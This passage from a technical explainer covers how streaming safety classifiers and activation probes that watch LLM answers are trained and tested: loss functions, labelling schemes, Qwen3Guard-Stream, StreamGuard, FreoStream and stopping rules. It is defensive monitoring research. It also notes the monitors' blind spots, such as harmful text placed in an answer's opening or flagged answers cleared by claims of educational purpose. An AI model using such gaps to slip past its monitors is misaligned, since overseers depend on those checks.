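$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_t),$$

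where $p_t$ is the classifier's score after $t$ tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p_t$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Since the loss adds up these terms for all prefixes, the classifier does best if it recognises a harmful answer as early as possible.

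The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, measures how well the model still predicts the next token, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include the term as regularisation, to limit how closely the model can fit the training labels. They give no figures for how much it helps.

Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers caught more harmful text at a fixed false-alarm rate. In Li, Sheng and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen2.5 classifiers raised more false alarms on partial responses than the smaller ones did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Sharma and colleagues' automated tests mainly scored complete responses.

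### Per-token scores and the cumulative maximum

There are two obvious choices for $p_t$. One is the score at the current token, $\sigma(z_t)$. The other is the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The cumulative maximum is closer to how a service uses the classifier, because a service that has stopped an answer doesn't restart it when the score drops. If a four-token answer has scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the service stops the answer at the second token, and the last two scores make no difference. The cumulative maximum replaces those two scores with 0.7, giving 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7.

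If this answer is harmless, the cross-entropy terms sum to 1.64 with per-token scores and 3.72 with the cumulative maximum, because the cumulative maximum counts the false alarm at the second token three times. If the answer is harmful, the sum falls from 6.57 to 3.37, because the classifier is no longer penalized for low scores after it has flagged the answer.

The drawback is that training gets less information from each answer. To decide how to adjust the weights, training works out how a small change in each score would affect the loss. With the cumulative maximum, small changes to the last two scores have no effect, so those tokens contribute nothing. Sharma and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable. They therefore start with per-token scores and move gradually to the cumulative maximum:

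$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, when the scores are still close to random, every token helps to correct them. The paper reports that the cumulative maximum improved performance, but again gives no figures.

### Two answers with the same opening

Copying the label to every prefix causes trouble when two answers start the same way. Suppose the reading app's training data contains "The murderer is the gardener", which is prohibited, and "The murderer is the last person most readers suspect", which is permitted. The prefix "The murderer is the" then appears once with each label. The classifier has to give it the same score $p$ both times, so its contribution to the loss is

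$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up to the earlier system, point out that the prefix itself is harmless and should get a low score.

A score of 0.5 is a correct forecast for the training data, where half of the answers with this opening turn out to be prohibited. On a live service the share might be one in a thousand, but a classifier trained on an even mix would still give the prefix 0.5. To produce a forecast, *Predict, Don't React* trains a linear head on likely continuations of each prefix instead of on the label of one finished answer.

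The cumulative maximum reduces the problem but does not remove it. For example, suppose a harmful and a harmless answer, each four tokens long, share their first two tokens, and the classifier correctly scores the last two tokens near 1 in the harmful answer and near 0 in the harmless one. With per-token scores, the loss is smallest when the shared tokens score 0.5. With the cumulative maximum, the shared tokens' score $p$ also becomes the score for the harmless answer's last two tokens, so the loss is roughly $-2\ln p - 4\ln(1-p)$. This is smallest at $p = 1/3$, which is still high for harmless text.

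### Softmax weights and averaging

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a small classifier that works like a value head but reads the activations of the model writing the answer. Their training labels covered the prompt and answer together. They changed the loss so that a harmful answer needs a high score somewhere, but not everywhere.

The first change is to average the logits over the latest $M$ tokens:

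$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16.$$

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 12, that one token would score almost 1 by itself, but the average logit is −1.1, which gives a score of 0.25. Averaging also delays the detection of real harm. If the logits jump from −2 to 3 when the harmful part begins, the average becomes positive only at the seventh harmful token.

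The second change is to weight the tokens in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

These softmax weights add up to 1, and a token with a higher average logit gets a larger weight. As the temperature $\tau$ (not the token index $\tau$ above) approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest average logit. As the temperature grows, the weights become more equal. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

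The invented example below compares two four-token answers, starting from the logits produced by the averaging step. The answers share their first two tokens. Answer A then becomes harmful. Answer B stays harmless, but the probe wrongly gives its third token a high score.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful): average logit | −2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| A: score | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
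| A: cross-entropy | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| A: weight | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.870 |
| B (harmless): average logit | −2 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| B: score | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| B: cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.05 | 0.13 |
| B: weight | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 |

With equal weights, the loss for answer A is 1.15, and 92% of it comes from the first two tokens, which the probe correctly gave low scores. With softmax weights, the loss is only 0.10, so training does little to raise the scores of the shared opening. For answer B, softmax weights raise the loss from 0.86 to 2.99, nearly all of it from the false alarm. This heavier penalty for false alarms suits a service where a single flag ends the answer.

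The probe can't get a low loss by giving every token a low score. If all four logits in answer A were −2, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 2.13. Training would then raise the scores, but training on harmless answers with the same opening would lower the opening's scores again. The scores should end up high only where harmful answers differ from harmless ones.

Weighting tokens by the absolute value of the logit would not work. In answer A, the two confident "harmless" scores would again get large weights and account for 0.84 of a total loss of 0.88.

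### How well the two changes work

To test the changes, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract CBRN information. The training data included no exchanges from these people. The researchers set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so a probe couldn't do better just by flagging more.

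The probe with neither averaging nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Each change helped, and the two together worked best. With both changes and activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum, including the version that phases it in gradually. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, while shorter and much longer ones did worse.

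The comparison with the cumulative maximum applies only to probes, so it doesn't show that Sharma and colleagues chose the wrong loss for their classifier, which was a whole language model and could adapt much more during training. The test also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even at the last token, so it shows which loss caught the most attacks but not which one exposed the least text before the flag.

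In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues, including Cunningham and Wei, argue that softmax weights still rely too much on a few tokens. They found that technical terms set off false alarms in harmless conversations about biology, even though the training data contained many such conversations. They think the loss is partly responsible, because a few high scores are enough to satisfy it.

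Their alternative averages the logits of the eight highest-scoring windows and compares the result with the label. A second loss term discourages uneven scores in harmless exchanges. They report that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, this improved recall by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. On more general data, the gain over the softmax loss was only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points on a measure that emphasises low false-alarm rates.

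The eight-window requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. Each token belongs to as many as 16 windows, so one extreme token could raise all eight. The second term may therefore matter more than would be expected from the number of windows.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activations in order to write the answer. The probe only has to multiply them by its weights and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token. One multiplication and one addition for each activation come to

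$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token.}$$

A separate classifier has to process the text itself, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A small model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe.

Google DeepMind has reached a similar figure in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes outperformed language-model classifiers at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The tests covered only prompts, not responses, and only cyberattacks, so the result may not carry over to unfinished answers.

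They also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A common type of probe, which combines tokens using softmax weights, raised too many false alarms on long text. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. They designed new probes to handle the change in length, but these did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

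On Cunningham and colleagues' attack data, the probe almost matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a serious drawback for a CBRN classifier. The researchers therefore use the probe as a first screen and send suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses someone else's model through an online service usually can't add one. The probe's weights only work for the model it was trained on or a closely related one. He et al. fine-tuned models to write in ciphers and found that the models' probes kept working.

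### Kelp

*Kelp*, a 2025 paper from Alibaba by Li, Wu and colleagues, instead assumes that a harmful answer starts out harmless and that its risk does not fall once harm has appeared. Its classifier, also called Kelp, reads the activations of the model writing the answer. Unlike a linear probe, it has a memory, and at every token it adjusts how much new evidence to store and how much old evidence to keep. The classifier has 20 million parameters. In a test with 1,024 output tokens, it added about 0.4 milliseconds per token, increasing the total writing time from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds.

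The loss has three parts. In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the logit for harm at token $t$, CE is the cross-entropy between the score and a label, and $N$ is 10 by default:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ends}} = \frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathrm{CE}(z_t, 0) + \sum_{t=T-N+1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}(z_t, y)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{changes}} = \operatorname{mean}\,|z_t - z_{t-1}|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{falls}} = \operatorname{mean}\,\max(0,\ z_{t-1} - z_t)$$

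The first part of the loss labels the opening ten tokens harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. The second penalises every change in the logit, which discourages brief spikes. The third penalises drops. The total loss is the first part plus a weighted sum of the other two. The subtraction in the paper's formula for the third part is reversed, which would penalise rises in the logit for harm, but the text describes a penalty on drops.

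This avoids copying a harmful label to every prefix, but it doesn't mark where the harm begins. If the logit rises once from −3 to 3, the second and third parts of the loss are the same whether the rise comes at token 20 or token 280. The classifier has to learn where the harm begins from similar text in other answers.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp on answers written by the model it was guarding. They counted an answer as flagged if any token was flagged. The table gives F1 scores on two prompt collections, WildGuard and S-Eval, for a simple probe and for versions with Kelp's memory, its loss, or both.

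| Version | WildGuard | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| With memory only | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| With new loss only | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| With both (Kelp) | 0.83 | 0.92 |

On WildGuard, the new loss made the simple probe worse and helped only when combined with the memory. This is probably because the loss trains the probe to give a high score at the end of a harmful answer, even if the answer ends with a harmless remark. A probe that reads only the current activations may have trouble doing that, while one with a memory can keep the earlier evidence.

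The S-Eval scores are less impressive than they look. Of S-Eval's 1,000 test answers, 533 were harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.70, which is exactly what one of the competing probes scored. On two smaller collections with images, all three competing probes got almost exactly the score for flagging everything, 0.71 on one and 0.75 on the other, while Kelp scored 0.80 on both. The competing probes seem to have wrongly flagged something in nearly every harmless answer, and a higher threshold or a less sensitive stopping rule might have raised their scores considerably.

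Kelp also had a stronger competitor in LlamaGuard3, a moderation model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data. LlamaGuard3 beat Kelp on WildGuard by 0.89 to 0.83 but lost on S-Eval by 0.79 to 0.92. It checked the text every ten tokens, so it had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

The best evidence for training on one label per answer comes from Kelp's results on Li, Sheng and colleagues' dataset, where the full-text classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B did badly on growing text. Kelp, which uses the activations of a model from the same family, raised false alarms on 2.0% of finished answers and 3.6% of growing ones, even though a single flagged token was enough to count as a false alarm. It missed only 0.9% of the harmful answers on growing text. The two classifiers differ in more than their loss, but Kelp's result shows that low false-alarm rates on growing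 text don't require a label for every token.

### Can the risk fall?

Li, Wu and colleagues checked the first half of their assumption by having another language model, Kimi-K2, find the first harmful word in each answer. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of cases, so labelling the opening harmless is usually correct, at least for answers like these. But an attacker could ask a model to skip the introduction, which would put harmful content in the opening, where the loss trains Kelp to give low scores. On S-Eval, F1 improved as $N$, the number of tokens labelled at each end, rose from 1 to 6, but declined when $N$ became too large.

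They didn't test the second half as directly. Finding the first harmful word doesn't test what comes after it, and the table compares versions with and without the whole loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on falls.

The assumption makes sense as a rule for stopping answers, because once an answer has disclosed prohibited information, a harmless ending doesn't undo the disclosure. But a classifier's estimate can reasonably fall when new text changes the meaning of what came before. In the earlier phishing example, the score may need to be high at the end of the email, in case nothing follows, and then fall once the explanation begins, a fall that Kelp's loss penalises.

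He and colleagues note that evidence of harm may also appear in separate parts of a harmful exchange, such as a request and a later elaboration. When they applied their penalty on uneven scores to harmful exchanges as well, detection got worse. This doesn't contradict Kelp's assumption, because the total risk can stay high while the latest words are harmless. But to keep its score high through those words, a classifier needs to remember earlier evidence.

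Other developers build the assumption into the labels instead of the loss. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that finds the first unsafe token in an answer and applies the answer's label to that token and all later ones. Lenin and colleagues likewise train token by token on unsafe answers, starting where the harm begins.

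## Training on where harm begins or on likely continuations

A developer who wants a separate label for each prefix has to decide whether the label should record if the text so far is harmful, which is detection, or how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, which is forecasting.

A detector and a forecaster score neutral prefixes differently. Suppose the reading app's model has written "The murderer is the", and 10 of 16 likely continuations name the gardener. A perfect detector scores this prefix 0 because the text has not yet named the murderer. A perfect forecaster scores it 10/16, or about 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, the forecaster stops the answer here, while the detector flags nothing until "gardener" appears.

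Both kinds of label are hard to get. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* mentions that human annotators often disagree about the exact token at which an answer becomes harmful. For their tests, Qwen3Guard's developers had people mark the first harmful sentence instead. To label training data, developers mostly rely on other models and rules of thumb.

### FineHarm

FineHarm is the dataset that Li and colleagues used to test full-text classifiers on growing text. They started with 43,628 answers, each labelled harmful or permitted as a whole, and produced word labels in three steps:

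1. A language model split each answer into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a permitted answer only if it had none.
3. In each harmful sentence, they labelled the content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and the function words (such as "the" and "of") as harmless. Every word in a harmless sentence got a harmless label.

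The result is 29,082 pairs of prompts and answers. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labeled harmful. Copying the answer's label to every word would therefore have changed the labels of about two-thirds of the words.

The part-of-speech rule is crude. In "The murderer is the gardener, whom the author hides in plain sight from the first page", it would mark "murderer", "gardener", "author" and "page" as harmful. But "murderer" comes before the app's rule is broken, and "author" and "page" reveal nothing. The labels also switch back to harmless at every "the", so they mark several onsets instead of one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss subtler aspects of meaning.

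The researchers had also tried two other methods of labeling tokens. One marked the tokens to which an ordinary model and an uncensored version of it gave very different probabilities. The other had GPT-4o-mini make an answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. Classifiers trained on these labels reached macro F1 scores of 89.92 and 92.76, compared with 97.91 for the part-of-speech rule. However, these scores measure verdicts on whole answers, so they don't show that the rule marks the right words.

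The second step may have caused a larger problem. The dataset lost 9% of its harmful answers but 45% of its permitted ones, apparently because the language model had marked at least one sentence in each of the permitted answers removed. The model was instructed to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences, and many permitted answers contain sensitive ones. A streaming classifier is most likely to raise a false alarm on those answers. Since the test set comes from the same filtered data, the F1 scores are probably higher than they would be on a live service.

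### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues trained their own classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, on FineHarm. During training, two scorers share one model. A token scorer scores each token, and a holistic scorer uses the model's activations at the last token to score the whole answer. The holistic scorer is used only in training, to give the shared model some information about how answers turn out.

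The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hol}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}$$

The first part is the cross-entropy between the token scores and the word labels, and the second is the cross-entropy between the holistic score and the answer's label. The third penalises disagreement between the two scorers. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the holistic score and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score, then

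$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\ln\bigl(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\bigr).$$

Suppose the holistic score is 0.9. If the highest token score is 0.2, this part of the loss is $-\ln 0.28 \approx 1.27$. If the highest token score is 0.9, this part falls to about 0.09. Training thus pushes the classifier to score at least one token as harmful when the answer as a whole looks harmful.

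Li and colleagues also want every token in a permitted answer to get a low score, but this formula doesn't enforce that. With a holistic score of 0.1 and a token score of 0.9, the loss is only 0.01. Raising the highest token score always lowers this part of the loss, so only the word labels train the token scorer to give low scores.

The test results fit this reading. The table gives the error rates without and then with the logic part.

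| Size of the monitor | False alarms | Missed harmful answers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1.1% → 3.9% | 10.1% → 4.8% | 94.78 → 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.5% → 2.1% | 8.5% → 2.0% | 92.53 → 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 0.7% → 2.3% | 7.6% → 2.8% | 96.13 → 97.45 |

The logic part at least halved the number of missed answers at all three sizes, but it also raised more false alarms at two of them.

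These scores on growing text are close to those of full-text classifiers of the same sizes on finished text, and the 7-billion-parameter monitor scored higher than its full-text counterpart. The word labels may not have been necessary, because Kelp did about as well on the same dataset with one label per answer. The largest monitor raised fewer false alarms than Kelp but missed more harmful answers.

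### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in its October 2025 report, has a full-text classifier and a streaming one. To train the streaming classifier, the team had to find the first harmful token in each harmful answer. It used forecasts of how partial answers would continue to find this token, but the final labels mark harm already present in the text.

For every prefix of a harmful answer, several language models write continuations, and the full-text version of Qwen3Guard judges each completed answer. This step marks the prefix as potentially harmful if at least 85% of the completed answers are harmful. The team chose 85% because that threshold agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

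According to the report, this step alone can overstate the risk of a harmless token, because models may write harmful continuations whatever the token is. So a larger model, Qwen3-235B, also judges the prefix, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The answer's label applies from the first token that both checks flag as harmful, and earlier tokens are labeled safe.

In the reading app, suppose 18 of 20 continuations (90%) of "The murderer is the" name the gardener. The first check flags the prefix, but the second cancels the flag because the prefix doesn't name a culprit. Once the word "gardener" appears, both checks flag the text. The first check can also cancel a flag from the second. In the earlier phishing example, the second check may flag the sample email as harmful, but most continuations could still turn out harmless.

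The finished classifier has two heads, which are small sets of weights on top of a shared language model. One judges the user's prompt after its last token, and the other judges the answer after every token. Each predicts a risk level and a category of harm. Instructions for making weapons fall under the violence category, and there is no separate category for CBRN.

The risk levels are safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial means the verdict could reasonably depend on the context or a service's rules. To find such cases, the Qwen team split its data in half and trained a strict and a permissive model on each half. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and a case became controversial if their verdicts differed. A service can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

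On seven English collections of answers, the streaming version with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the full-text version. Both averages use whichever mode did better on each collection. A service has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers, so its scores would probably be somewhat lower.

### StreamGuard

StreamGuard, which the company SB Intuitions described in April 2026 in *Predict, Don't React*, is trained to forecast. Its target for each prefix is the value introduced earlier, the average harmfulness of the ways the answer might continue. Nobody can list every continuation, so the researchers sample some:

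$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\bigl(x,\ y_{\le t},\ \text{continuation } m\bigr)$$

Here $O$ is again the judge's score, and $M$ is 16. Four models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, each write four continuations. The judge is the full-text version of Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

Suppose the four models continue "The murderer is the", and the judge gives 1 to a completed answer that names the culprit and 0 to any other. If the models name the gardener in 4, 3, 2 and 1 of their four attempts, the target is

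$$\hat v_t = \frac{4+3+2+1}{16} = 0.625.$$

The cross-entropy for this prefix is $-0.625\ln p - 0.375\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest when the classifier's score $p$ is 0.625. Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. If they were independent, the standard error would be about 0.12, so another sixteen could easily give 0.5 or 0.75. These errors should partly cancel over many training prefixes.

The next table compares three kinds of training target for an answer that does name the gardener. The forecasts are invented.

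| Prefix | Copied label | Detection | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| "The murderer is the" | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| "The murderer is the gardener" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging is one way to combine the 16 scores. Taking the maximum instead treats a prefix as harmful if any continuation is harmful, and taking the minimum does so only if all of them are. The researchers trained a version of StreamGuard with each rule. The last column below gives the false-alarm rate on XSTest-Resp, a collection in which the permitted answers resemble dangerous ones.

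| Rule | Target in the example | Average F1 on answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 81.9 | 4.5% |
| Median | 1 | 81.2 | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 1 | 79.0 | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 0 | 80.9 | 4.1% |

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, but not every token needs a target. A version trained with targets at only every eighth token after the first also reached an F1 of 81.9. This cuts the continuations needed for a 300-token answer from 4,800 to roughly 600. The targets are attached to pieces of text instead of token numbers, so other developers can reuse them for models that tokenize text differently. A classifier based on Google's Gemma 3, with only 1 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 81.3 when trained on targets prepared for Llama 3.

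StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9 over six collections, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict, a detector of the same size. StreamGuard did better on five collections and worse on HarmBench. About half of the average gain came from one collection, SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scored 69.2 against 64.6. The smaller Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B-strict averaged 81.0, only 0.9 points below StreamGuard.

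It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from forecasting, because StreamGuard is built on Llama 3 and Qwen3Guard on Qwen3, and the two were trained on different data. StreamGuard's training data included the training portions of three of the six test collections. The paper doesn't include a fairer test, which would train the same model twice on the same answers, once with detection labels and once with forecasts.

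### FreoStream

FreoStream (Wang and colleagues, June 2026) uses a forecast only after a detector has flagged a token. The detector is the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, with 0.6 billion parameters. After a flag, a second copy of the model with additional trained weights summarises how the answer is likely to continue, reasons in writing about the whole answer, and gives a verdict. The answer keeps streaming in the meantime, and the system blocks it only if the second verdict is also "unsafe".

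The researchers trained the second copy on 6,240 examples. GPT-4o read the text before a flag and predicted the rest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the prediction with the actual continuation. The researchers discarded poor predictions, then gave GPT-4o the correct verdict and had it write the reasoning.

FreoStream also gives the streaming detector further training. In machine learning, a gradient is the list of adjustments to the weights that would change the loss fastest. The researchers calculate one gradient from token-level safety labels, $g_s$, and another from the reasoning examples, $g_r$. They keep only the part of $g_r$ that points along $g_s$, and add it:

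$$g = g_s + \lambda\,c\,g_s = (1+\lambda c)\,g_s, \qquad c = \frac{g_r \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}$$

This is meant to transfer safety knowledge from the reasoning examples. But the result is a multiple of $g_s$, so the reasoning examples change only the size of each step, not its direction, unless $1+\lambda c$ becomes negative. Much of the benefit may simply come from training longer on token labels, which the researchers obtained from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

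Testing the parts separately shows that they do different jobs. For the table below, GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 judged whether the system had refused a permitted request or let an attack succeed.

| Version | Permitted requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original streaming detector | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| With further training only | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| With the second check only | 7.1% | 17.1% |
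| With both (FreoStream) | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The second check accounts for nearly all of the drop in refusals, and the further training accounts for the drop in successful attacks. This fits the design, because the second check can only cancel flags, not raise them. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, FreoStream cut refusals from 19.4% to 9.4% and successful attacks from 8.6% to 6.4%.

Two of the four attack methods in the test also appeared in the training data. On the other two, the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o still fell, from 4.0% to 2.3% for EquaCode and from 36.3% to 27.4% for WordGame. Wang and colleagues also report gains with larger detectors, but the 16.7% refusal rate they give in that comparison for the original 8-billion-parameter detector doesn't match the rates of about 11% in their main results.

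The reduction in refusals is large, but it may not be due to prediction. The second check can also write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the researchers removed the prediction and the reasoning only together. If the service sends tokens immediately, the user keeps receiving text during the extra time before the second verdict arrives.

In one example from the paper, a user asks for a step-by-step guide to constructing a hypothetical fraud scenario for educational purposes. The detector flags the answer, and the second check clears it because of the educational purpose. That decision may well be right, but attackers also claim educational purposes, and a check that can only cancel flags gives them a possible way to get a flagged answer through.

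### Stopping text that has done nothing wrong

One objection to forecasting is that it stops answers because of text that has not been generated. In the reading app, a forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 stops every answer that begins "The murderer is the", including the 6 in 16 that would not have revealed the murderer.

The problem is worst at the start of an answer, where the forecast depends almost entirely on the prompt. In FineHarm, about 68% of the answers to harmful prompts are harmful. A forecaster that had learned this average but couldn't tell the harmful prompts apart would score the first token of every such answer at 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, it would in effect be a prompt classifier, stopping all of these answers, including refusals. *Predict, Don't React* therefore advises against using models whose continuations make every generic opening look risky.

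StreamGuard's false alarms don't support the strongest version of this objection. On XSTest-Resp, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the permitted answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict wrongly flagged 4.6%, a difference of less than one answer. But XSTest-Resp tests whether alarming words mislead a classifier. Answers that begin by going along with a harmful request and then turn harmless would test the objection better.

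Whether early stops are worthwhile depends on how the service releases text. With a one-token buffer, a perfect detector could keep "gardener" off the screen without stopping any permitted answer. Forecasting is more useful when a service sends tokens immediately, particularly if the first prohibited token reveals all the prohibited information. It can also help when a detector is slow to recognise harm. If the detector recognises harm quickly, waiting for harm to begin is less risky with long instructions, because their first few tokens disclose little.

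FreoStream largely avoids the objection, because its forecast can never stop an answer that the detector would have let through. For the same reason, it can't prevent exposure before the detector's first flag.

### Errors from the models that supply the labels

The models that write and judge the continuations limit how accurate a forecast can be. Suppose every continuation of a prefix is harmful, but the judge misses a quarter of them. The target will be about 0.75 instead of 1, and sampling 160 continuations instead of 16 won't correct the error. If the judge never detects some kind of harm, the target is 0, and the classifier learns to allow it.

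StreamGuard's judge had an F1 of only 83.6 on finished answers from the same six collections, although some of the disagreements may reflect errors in the collections or different rules about what counts as harmful. Strict mode also treats controversial text as harmful, so StreamGuard learns to predict controversy as well as clear harm.

The results also depend on which models write the continuations. The researchers trained one version of StreamGuard on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone and another on continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone. Of the 813 harmful answers mentioned earlier, the Llama version missed 4.6% and the Qwen version missed 7.8%. Perhaps the Qwen model more often gave dangerous openings a harmless ending, which would have lowered the targets. Using all four models gave an average F1 of 81.9, higher than the 80.9 and 80.4 from the single-model versions. But the model that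 a service runs may refuse more or less often than this mixture.

Detection labels have the same weakness. A language model picked out the harmful sentences in FineHarm, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels depend on sampled continuations, a full-text classifier and a second judge. Forecasting is more vulnerable to errors in the continuations because it does not separately check the text already written.

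Qwen3Guard models also supplied labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and FreoStream. If these models all miss the same kinds of harm, comparing the three systems may not reveal it. The test collections mostly cover general harms such as violence, crime and hate speech, so good scores on them are weak evidence that any of these classifiers would recognise technical content about CBRN weapons.

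## Stopping rules and whether they act in time

A streaming classifier, whether it detects harm or forecasts it, produces a series of scores, and the service needs a stopping rule to turn them into a decision. In the exposure formula, the rule helps set $f$, the position at which the classifier can flag the answer, so two services with the same classifier but different rules can expose different amounts of text.

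### Five rules and ten scores

Suppose a classifier gives the first ten tokens of an answer these scores, and the prohibited text starts at token 6:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The high score at token 3 is a mistake, perhaps caused by an alarming word in a harmless sentence. The threshold is 0.5, so the classifier flags tokens 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. In this simplified example, the service sends every token immediately and the checks take no time.

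| Stopping rule | Stops at token | Prohibited tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| First score over the threshold | 3 | 0 |
| Two flagged tokens in total | 6 | 1 |
| Average of the last three scores over the threshold | 8 | 3 |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | 9 | 4 |
| Scoring only every fifth token | 10 | 5 |

Stopping at the first high score looks best here only by luck, because the classifier mistakenly gave token 3 a high score. If the answer had been harmless, with low scores from token 4 onwards, only this rule of the five would still have stopped it. The same mistake helped the rule that counts two flags in total, which would otherwise have stopped at token 8.

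The moving average stays at or below 0.4 until token 8, where it reaches $(0.6+0.4+0.7)/3 \approx 0.57$. The rule that requires two consecutive flags restarts its count after the score dips at token 7. Scoring every fifth token skips the mistake, but scoring every third token would have included it.

The rules also perform differently on long answers. Suppose again that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the tokens in permitted answers, and that the errors are independent. The table shows the share of permitted answers that each rule would stop.

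| Stopping rule | 500-token answers | 2,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| First score over the threshold | 39% | 86% |
| Two flagged tokens in total | 9% | 59% |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | 0.05% | 0.2% |

A running total of flags never resets, so scattered mistakes add up over a long answer. Requiring two flags in a row is much safer against them, and delays the stop by only one token when the harm is obvious. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses this rule, and *Predict, Don't React* adopts it for its tests on answers. But real errors tend to come in runs, and a run of 20 wrong flags would wrongly trigger all three rules in the table.

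### How many flags to wait for

The Streaming Content Monitor ends an answer once it has flagged $k$ tokens in total. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for filtering children's content, where a miss is worse, and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people.

As $k$ grew in their test, recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, so the share of harmful answers missed rose from about 1% to 9%. Precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98. Given the mix of answers in the test set, the false-alarm rate must have dropped from roughly 15% to 1.5%.

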